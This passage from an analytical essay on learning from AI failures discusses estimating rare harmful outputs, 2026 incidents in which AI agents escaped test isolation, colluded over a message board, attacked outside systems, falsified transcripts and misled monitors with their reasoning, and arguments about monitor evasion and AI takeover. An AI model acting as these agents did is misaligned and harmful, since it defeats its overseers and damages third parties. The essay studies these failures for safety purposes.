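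Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of a harmful answer, and one query in 1,000 has at least a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the query is ten times as rare. The method assumes that this pattern continues. The exponent is then about 2.7 for one query in 10,000, a chance of one in 460, and about 1.8 for one query in 100,000, a chance of one in 60. A deployment of 100,000 queries would therefore probably include one with at least a one in 60 chance of a harmful answer, although no query in the test came close to that.

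The researchers converted each test result, a probability p, to the score −log(−log p) and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores. They tested this on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 per cent of the time. Across all their sample sizes, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large.

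These are good results for such a difficult problem, but the test and deployment queries came from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum examined deployments that include a rare kind of input missing from the test set. The line then describes only the common inputs, so the forecast can be far too low. On real prompts labelled toxic in a dataset, the forecast underestimated the highest risk of an offensive reply for all eleven models they tried. They propose training the model so that its risk follows the line more closely, which reduced the squared forecast error about sixtyfold in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. Nobody has shown that this works for catastrophic behaviour in a frontier model.

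Other methods make rare failures easier to sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes creating unsafe versions of a model, collecting their harmful answers, and correcting for how much less likely the original model is to give them. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 attempts to see one failure. But each estimate covers only one query, so someone still has to know which queries to try.

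In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search across queries instead. They generate prompts from a defined mathematical distribution and move in stages towards those that produce more extreme behaviour, tracking the probability at each stage. As few as 200 evaluations can be enough. They applied the method to excessively long and repetitive answers, and warn that the probabilities describe their artificial prompts, not real use.

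The method OpenAI's researchers tested comes closest to measuring real use. Williams and colleagues take recent conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count misbehaviour. Forecasts for three releases were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, it was no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, largely because many rates had hardly changed.

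The researchers' worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which better engineering may reduce. GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in the replayed conversations at close to the rate it did in real use, so replaying conversations largely avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested.

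Replaying old conversations cannot reveal failures that depend on tools the old model lacked or uses it was never put to. It can also miss rare failures, because it covers only a sample of conversations. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Judging a claim of "N uses without incident"

Suppose a developer reports ten million conversations without a serious incident. By the 3/n rule, the rate would be below 3 in ten million. These questions show how much of that claim survives:

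1. **What did the developer count as an incident?** It should have chosen the definition before looking at the record.
2. **Does the unit fit the question?** Conversations can measure a known error. They are poor evidence about a hidden disposition, however many there are.
3. **How many uses did anyone check?** The public may notice a conspicuous incident, but subtle ones need a monitor. If monitors read a random tenth of the conversations, one million remain.
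4. **How many involved the current version, tools, permissions and safeguards?** If half did, 500,000 remain.
5. **How clustered were they?** If they came from 100 applications, with 5,000 conversations in each and a correlation of 0.01, they are worth about 9,800 independent ones.
6. **How many failures would the monitors catch?** If they catch 80 per cent, the bound is about one incident in 2,600 conversations, more than a thousand times the original figure.
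7. **Could the model tell when someone was watching?** If so, the bound may apply only to its behaviour under observation.
8. **Did anyone try hard to make it fail?** If nobody did, the record provides little evidence about attackers.
9. **How much use comes next?** At one incident in 2,600, another ten million conversations would produce about 3,800 incidents.

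## Whether serious AI failures give observable warning

Some failures are too rare to count, whatever units of exposure a developer chooses. Reactor analysts had this problem with core meltdowns, so they studied precursors instead, and frontier AI now has precursor histories too. In the best documented one, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents had been doing similar things on a smaller scale since May, and some people at OpenAI had noticed.

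### Two months of signs at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs such tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wants to measure a model's full ability. It relied on isolation instead, so the agents were not supposed to reach the internet or each other. But they all used one internal server, which supplied them with software packages. OpenAI gives the chronology in its technical report on the incident:

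| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note on the server, during training, asking other agents for a missing file | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, one team saw an agent using the notes as a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | An alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
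| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Security staff found the administrator access, rebuilt the server and removed a password-like credential that the agents shared |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and started a new message board | Evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories | No recorded response |
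| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced an intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July started an investigation, which found the link to Hugging Face a day later. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July |

The knowledge was spread across people who did not put it together. One team had seen the message board in May, as had the responders of 27 June. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that it existed or what it meant, so they responded to a compromised server rather than to agents cooperating against instructions. Babcock & Wilcox had a similar problem before Three Mile Island. Near-miss bias may also have contributed on 27 June, since the agents had not yet done any visible harm.

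One early event resembled the later intrusion even more closely. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the July intrusion, agents found Hugging Face credentials during unrelated research that users had accidentally made public, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the intrusion, but both events involved the same company and the same kind of access.

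OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, says they "should have".

### Why the repair did not hold

The July repair closed the route the agents had used to gain administrator access, and rebuilding the server happened to erase the message board. Neither step changed what had made the agents look for a route, and by just after midnight on 8 July they were back on the internet.

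The test itself was part of the reason. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of the tasks are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up on these tasks, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and find the board.

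Training had strengthened the habit, because in some tasks the intended tools did not work and agents received a reward for finding an unauthorised workaround. OpenAI later found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model behind the intrusion. That model had also been in training while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. In Bishop and Bloomfield's terms, the engineers had blocked one input but left the rest of the fault in place.

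OpenAI later went further: it shut down the model, paused some of its training, and began rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible. It also now has a second model read agents' written reasoning during training and evaluation. After an alert of the highest severity, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so this rule would have stopped the evaluation two weeks before the intrusion if someone had rated the alert that severe.

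OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its review methods using what it learned from this incident, and it is easier to catch a known failure in old records than a new kind of failure as it happens.

### What outside investigators found

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board. But of the 533 agents that had been active on it for at least four hours when the attack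 began, over 90 per cent took part.

OpenAI had set up these runs as separate trials, but the message board linked them, so the 700 attacks were not independent failures. One agent's discovery reached hundreds of others within hours, and some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group.

The agents were mostly trying to learn how an automated scorer would judge them. They had already got the answers to their tasks by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

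No agent told a human what was happening, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. Confidential reporting works in aviation because pilots are willing to describe their own mistakes. A developer cannot assume that its agents will do the same, even when they recognise a problem.

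### When a system can change its own record

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, falsely showed an agent running one command when the computer had run another. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed some cases the investigators already knew of. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests. The agents said their aim was to deceive the scorer, and they showed little interest in deceiving people.

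OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two statements may concern different logs, but neither organisation explains the difference.

A record with ordinary gaps can still put an upper bound on the rate of misconduct. Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 transcripts, finds no serious misconduct, and would recognise it in 90 per cent of the transcripts that accurately record it. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound is about one in 3,000. If half of the agents that misbehave also falsify the relevant part of the record, the monitor catches only 45 per cent of misconduct and the bound doubles to about one in 1,500. If all of them do, the clean record provides no bound.

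The important figure is therefore the share of serious misconduct that agents conceal, which the 7 per cent figure doesn't measure. Analysts can estimate accidental gaps by checking a random sample against the original events. Deliberate gaps are harder to estimate because agents create them where they have something to hide, and they may have altered the sample too.

Wijk and colleagues doubt that agents hid anything large, because tampering that leaves no trace is much harder than the tests they saw, and they would have expected to find cases in between. This argument is reasonable for the days they studied, which ended on 13 July. But between then and 19 July, agents gained far greater control of OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. The investigators think it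 unlikely that agents had altered the board, but cannot rule it out.

The best protection is a second record that the agents cannot reach. Hugging Face happened to have one. When OpenAI contacted the company on 20 July about credentials found among the agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response to the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the outside account that the agents used for storage.

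Most transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The analysis agents made errors and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception, but were not confident that they would have detected it.

### Anthropic's four incidents

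The events at OpenAI led Anthropic to search its own records. It first examined about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. That search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. In them, staff found a fourth incident, the one from January involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

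Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is useful, but four known cases are a weak test of the search. A search that catches only 47 per cent of such incidents would still have a 5 per cent chance of finding all four. The test is weaker still because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

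All four incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped once it recognised that the system was real.

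The January incident was a missed warning. If Anthropic had found it at the time, it could have checked the partner's other exercises before running later models in them. The lesson might also have helped other companies, since breaches at three AI labs involved the same vendor, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Milder signs had also appeared earlier. Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and it had described both in earlier published reports. In one business simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal that a model might behave as badly as Mythos 5 did. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with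 no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was real.

Another warning sign came from a comparison of two versions of Mythos 5, one of which Anthropic trained without certain exercises that teach a model to respect limits. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake. A test that could have given a clearer warning was designed only after the incidents. On that test, a version trained with a wider set of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

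Anthropic also revised its first explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures because Claude repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers then reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic says it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

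METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026.

### Whether the warnings will last

These histories give some support to the view that serious AI failures have usable precursors. All of the behaviour had earlier signs, such as the notes agents left before they organised an attack and the small excuses models made before large ones. The circumstances also recur. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, accidentally set up a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve. AISI reports that the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off an alert. Developers can look in advance for this combination of an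 unsolvable task, a persistent model and a weak barrier.

People can also act on such signs. In a separate incident that AISI disclosed in August, agents in one of its tests took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI then paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. AISI resumed most of the paused evaluations only after the first phase of this work, whereas OpenAI had restarted its evaluations within two days of the July repair.

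Known incidents include only those that somebody found. Suppose each misbehaving agent has a 1 per cent chance of setting off an alert, independently of the others. An alert is practically certain if 700 agents misbehave, but a single misbehaving agent will go unnoticed 99 times in 100. This may partly explain why OpenAI had several alerts while Anthropic's January incident, a single run, stayed hidden for seven months. Failures involving many agents could therefore give plenty of warning, while rare failures involving a single agent give almost none.

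Detection may also be getting worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网科技 on these findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any reasoning. The previous best was about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

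AISI also told models to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so about 16 per cent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a version without safeguards and told it to escape, so these figures measure the model's ability to escape undetected rather than its tendency to try.

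Reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor only if that reasoning is reliable. OpenAI's agents discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning, so a monitor that read it would probably have caught them. During the PyPI incident, however, Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors by repeatedly claiming that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could see the reasoning, and about 50 per cent when researchers removed it. Running monitors both with and without access to the reasoning would be safer than choosing one kind.

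On this evidence, precursors were available in 2026, and the main failures were in noticing them, connecting them and acting on them. Organisations can fix those problems. But the evidence comes from models that mostly made little effort to avoid detection, and AISI's results are a good reason not to assume that later models will behave the same way. Whether there would be time to act on a warning from a much more capable system is a separate question.

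### Who has to be told

Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July helped solve the case because OpenAI could compare it with its own alert. There was no comparable announcement of the earlier signs. In May, OpenAI's staff had no routine way to tell other developers that agents given impossible tasks were contacting each other, and the law did not clearly require them to tell anyone.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of its categories require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.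 Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count. The falsified transcripts come closest to this category, but a company could argue that the agents were only trying to fool a test's scorer. The notes and internet access in May would be even harder to fit into it.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines these by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An accompanying voluntary code sets deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The July intrusion might well qualify as a serious incident, but the earlier signs probably would not. In addition, the duty applies to providers of models on the EU market, but the model that drove the intrusion was for internal research only.

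Both laws are better suited to learning from accidents than from precursors. American nuclear plants, by contrast, must report every rapid shutdown, including those that cause no damage. But a lower threshold means analysts must sort through thousands of minor reports, and companies may become less candid if each report can be used against them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses when reports should be compulsory, how to handle near misses, and whether a regulator or some other agency should receive them. NASA's role in collecting pilots' reports suggests that compulsory reporting of serious harm, with a protected channel for everything else, could work for AI.

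Much currently depends on what companies choose to publish. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI had given no date for providing them. The technical report came out on 26 August, after Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Legal pressure can force a company to disclose information, but it also gives other companies a reason to keep fewer records.

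Outside evaluators working inside a company can see far more than a regulator who receives a short report. At OpenAI, they read unedited transcripts, asked for more data when the first set proved incomplete, and substantially revised their account as a result. But OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove confidential material, though the evaluators say they noted anything important that it removed. They also write that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their wording.

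The independent review did not cover the events of May or the quality of OpenAI's response. The public therefore has an independent account of how the agents behaved, but only OpenAI's own account of why the alert of 27 June did not stop the evaluation. Understanding why the alert did not stop it matters at least as much for learning from precursors. The Kemeny Commission could investigate both the reactor and the people who had ignored the earlier warning, but no one has yet had that authority over an AI developer.

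## Whether AI failures can be survived and repaired

The Kemeny Commission could investigate Three Mile Island because the accident left the owner, the regulator and the public able to respond. Learning from failure is acceptable only if somebody remains able to make repairs and the total harm expected from failures before a repair takes effect stays within what society accepts.

Suppose a shop's AI agent handles 10,000 refunds a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, at an average cost of $50. If the shop takes two weeks to notice and repair the fault, it loses 140 × $50, or $7,000. Suppose each repair removes only 70 per cent of the remaining failure rate, the average in the Department of Defense's data, and each further repair takes another two weeks. The total loss is

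$7,000 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + …) = $10,000.

A shop that can afford $10,000 can learn this way, although every repair is imperfect.

Suppose engineers expect a more powerful system to cause 20 deaths in ordinary accidents before they repair it, and estimate a one in 10,000 chance that it will kill everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that chance adds 800,000 expected deaths, so preventing every ordinary accident would barely change the total. Ordinary accidents would account for more expected deaths only if the chance of killing everyone were below one in 400 million. Engineers could not establish a chance that low from any operating record, and nobody would be left to repair the system after the first such failure.

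### The argument that there is no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that advanced AI belongs with the second example. Today's AI systems can't kill everyone or stop people from changing the systems' goals. At some point AI systems could do both, and from then on people would depend on the systems never wanting to. Developers can only test alignment methods (ways to give AI the goals they intend) before that point, but the methods have to work after it.

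Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing weaker AI systems to testing whether a colleague would make a safe dictator by giving him mock powers over a town. The townspeople could still overpower him, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that researchers can learn something from such tests but doubt that they can learn enough, because a powerful AI would have options that researchers could not safely give it in a test, and because researchers understand AI far less well than engineers understand spacecraft.

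Even well-understood machines can lose their means of repair. Engineers built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage its ageing battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and the engineers never regained contact.

### Four ways to gain decisive power

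Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, works out more precisely when a failure would be final. He looks for the first moment when AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage", which means roughly that they would succeed if they tried to kill or disempower all humans. Until then, people are protected by what AI can't do. Afterwards they rely on its motives. He distinguishes four forms of this advantage:

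| Form | What AI systems could do | Prospects for preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent could take over without help from other AI agents | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent |
| Coordination | A group could take over together, and is able to coordinate | Harder, though people could block communication or rely less on AI for defence |
| Short-term correlation | Agents acting separately within a short period could disempower humanity | Harder still, because blocking communication is not enough |
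| Long-term correlation | Agents acting separately over a long period could do the same | Easier, because people have time to correct each attempt |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI ever has this power. But the best defence against one very capable AI may be other capable AIs, which could then act together. AIs that never communicate might also act at the same time, because a war gave them all an opportunity or one AI's visible attempt encouraged the rest. This could be a common-cause failure if the AIs are copies of one model, since copies are likely to respond to the same opportunity in the same way.

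A critical try can be safe. Carlsmith points out that anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water is betting their life that it isn't poisoned, and that bet is nearly always safe. People also landed on the Moon on the first attempt, after learning what they needed in less dangerous settings. The dispute is therefore about whether AI developers can learn what they need in safer settings that are similar enough to the dangerous one.

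### When trial and error breaks down

Trial and error can also fail without a sudden takeover, because engineers can't fix problems they don't see. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers suppress the messages, and the product keeps failing silently. Wentworth thinks AI developers do something similar when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers, because this rewards answers that look good, including those with faults the raters miss.

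People may also not know what to look for. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator and publishes the plans without asking whether it could be turned into a bomb. Or the harm may take decades to appear, as it did with leaded petrol. That failure was survivable, but some countries kept selling leaded petrol for cars until 2021, about a century after it first went on sale.

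Wentworth concludes that researchers should focus on cases where trial and error fails, since humanity probably survives the others anyway. This is a good reason to work on those cases, but it doesn't show that they are likely.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, gives a more direct reason to expect hidden failures. Its author considered most current models pretty well aligned, but thought developers had so far met only the easy kind of misalignment, in which models wrote down their bad reasoning or misbehaved openly, and people could check the results. Correcting such faults provides little evidence about faults that nobody can check. The author proposes testing alignment methods on models that researchers have deliberately given hidden faults, because the researchers then know what the faults are. This lets them use trial and error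 on something closer to the dangerous case, if the deliberate faults resemble those that arise in ordinary training.

### Replies from gradual progress and adaptation

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls their thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Many critics expect a long series of intermediate systems. They argue that any tendency to pursue hidden goals should cause small failures before it can cause fatal ones, because a system that makes mistakes at everything else will also make mistakes at hiding them. The incidents of 2026 fit this expectation.

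But the argument works only if misaligned systems act before they can cause irreversible harm. A system that understood its position would have a reason to wait until it could. People would have more chances to learn if there were a wide gap in ability between the first systems that would try something harmful and the first that would succeed at something irreversible, but a narrow gap might leave them no chance at all.

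*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems could cross the gap in small steps. Developers would first build one they could trust with research tasks that take a human expert a year. They would ask it to build a successor they could trust with two-year tasks, and so on. No system would have to align one vastly more capable than itself, and each would have more labour available for checking than the last.

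Small steps can still add up to a large error. If each handover has a 2 per cent chance of introducing an unnoticed fault, 20 handovers have a 33 per cent chance of introducing at least one. The essay answers that partly aligned systems would help to build better aligned ones, so later systems might correct earlier mistakes. This seems possible if the first system honestly wants to do the work. A critic of the essay objected that people would first need a way to tell good alignment research from bad. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers a similar path, from an AI that is more or less under control to one that fully accepts correction, but still concludes that trying to build such a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

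The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their optimism on how slowly society adopts technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from the products people build with them and from the spread of those products. Organisations have to change how they work before they benefit, and they move slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. This gives regulators and users time to find problems and build defences, as they did with electricity. The argument is strong for hospitals and power grids but weaker for AI developers, who can use a new model the day they finish training it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before slow adoption could have protected anyone.

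### Catching and correcting misalignment

*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, proposes a way to align AI models without having to get it right on the first try. Developers train a model and audit it with many different methods, including behavioural tests and examination of its internal activity. Bowman compares these audits to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. If developers find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. Once a model passes, they release it gradually and keep monitoring it.

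Repeating the loop also selects for models that evade the audits. Suppose half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, 49 per cent produce a misaligned one that the audits catch, and 1 per cent produce a misaligned one that passes. The loop ends at the first model to pass, which has a 1 in 51 chance of being misaligned. If only 1 per cent of attempts produce an aligned model, 98 per cent produce a misaligned one that is caught, and 1 per cent produce a misaligned one that passes, the chance is one in two. The developer would need about two attempts on average in the first case and 50 in the second, so a long run of failed audits is evidence that the model that eventually passes may be misaligned.

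Bowman thinks developers with a full set of excellent audits might repeat the loop thousands of times without weakening the audits much, but if they had only two or three audits, a few repetitions could make them ineffective. He intends the method for models of roughly human-expert ability. Models far better than people at reasoning about AI safety might find ways around the audits that no human tester would think of. He hopes that by the time such models exist, earlier models will be doing much of the safety research.

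He also wrote that nearly all the misalignment seen by then was of a kind that thorough testing before release could have caught. But that depends on having a suitable test before release, and in the later case of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic designed one only after the incidents.

Ajeya Cotra, an outside investigator of the July intrusion, argued in August 2026 that there may not be another warning as clear as that one. She expected that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to keep operating undetected inside an AI company. They could then weaken its monitoring and recruit newer models while the company handed them more of its work.

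She judged the incident to be more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. There is no agreed way to measure that distance, and controlling one company's computers is still far from controlling a country. But even if she is wrong about the distance, her warning holds as long as OpenAI's agents were easy to notice mainly because they were trying to fool a scorer and had no reason to hide from people. A developer that waits for an equally obvious incident before acting may wait too long.

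### What survival can show

Humanity has so far survived every technology it has built. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that a record of this kind can make catastrophes look too rare, because nobody is left to record the worst ones. ("Anthropic" here refers to the conditions for observers to exist, not to the company.)

If 100 planets each had a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves survivors one time in ten, about 50 would escape it and about five more would have survivors. Observers would therefore exist on about 55 planets, and only five of these, or 9 per cent, would have a catastrophe in their past. Anyone who estimated the risk from these planets' histories would put it at less than a fifth of its true value. If catastrophes never left survivors, no observers would find one in their planet's past, however high the risk.

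The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the comparison with ordinary survivorship bias in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The disagreement is about whether our own existence counts as evidence. Suppose a planet's chance of destruction is either 1 per cent or 50 per cent a century, and both seemed equally likely at first. After one century, survival raises the probability of the lower figure to

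0.99 / (0.99 + 0.50) ≈ 66 per cent.

An outsider watching the planet would reach the same answer. The inhabitants could not have observed their own destruction, but their survival was still more likely if the risk was low. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, every member of a firing squad misses the prisoner. The prisoner has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he could not have observed his own death.

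Thomas's objection seems right when the danger was present throughout the record. It does not make AI's record good evidence of safety, because earlier models probably couldn't have taken over, whatever their goals were. If so, survival was almost certain and provides almost no evidence about a model that could take over. Near misses avoid the dispute because people survive to observe them.

### Grounding, recall and rollback

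One order can ground every airliner of a type, and those in the air can still land. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or restore an earlier version within hours, whereas the Boeing 737 MAX stayed on the ground for 20 months while engineers changed it.

Rolling back to an earlier version of a model does not undo what the newer version has already done. A stolen password works until someone replaces it, even if the developer deletes the model that stole it. The earlier version may also have the same fault. And withdrawing a model is practical only if users can manage without it. Airlines could fly other aircraft when regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, but a company that relied on one model for programming, customer service and security would have strong reasons to leave it running.

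A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. The developer can release a corrected version, but anyone can keep the old copy and train away its safeguards. Suppose use of a published model halves every six months. Its total future use then equals about 8.7 months (6/ln 2) of use at the initial rate. A fault found on the first day would cause as many failures as the same fault in a hosted model used steadily at that rate and withdrawn after 8.7 months. People who keep the model to misuse it may never give it up.

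Developers who publish a model's weights need stronger evidence of safety beforehand because they give up most of their ability to repair failures later. Theft of the weights reduces that ability just as much.

### The pace of learning and the pace of change

Aircraft and reactors change slowly enough for old lessons to stay useful, but AI models change much faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025 and reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks.

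At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. The table applies this to some delays in learning from failure:

| Delay | Months | Growth in time horizon over an equal period |
|---|---|---|
| First sign at OpenAI to the investigation that found the intrusion | 2.2 | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's January incident to its discovery | 7 | 4 times |
| Davis-Besse event to Three Mile Island | 18 | 32 times |
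| First 737 MAX crash to the aircraft's return to service | 25 | 120 times |

An AI developer that learned as slowly as Boeing would apply its lesson to a very different system from the one that failed. Even the seven-month delay is long for an AI developer. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after its predecessor.

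The rate at which METR's time horizons double looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for more uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

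It is much less certain how far the trend applies outside tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with figures for real work inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. From June to October, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Task length is also an imperfect measure of danger, since a model could do serious damage in a short task.

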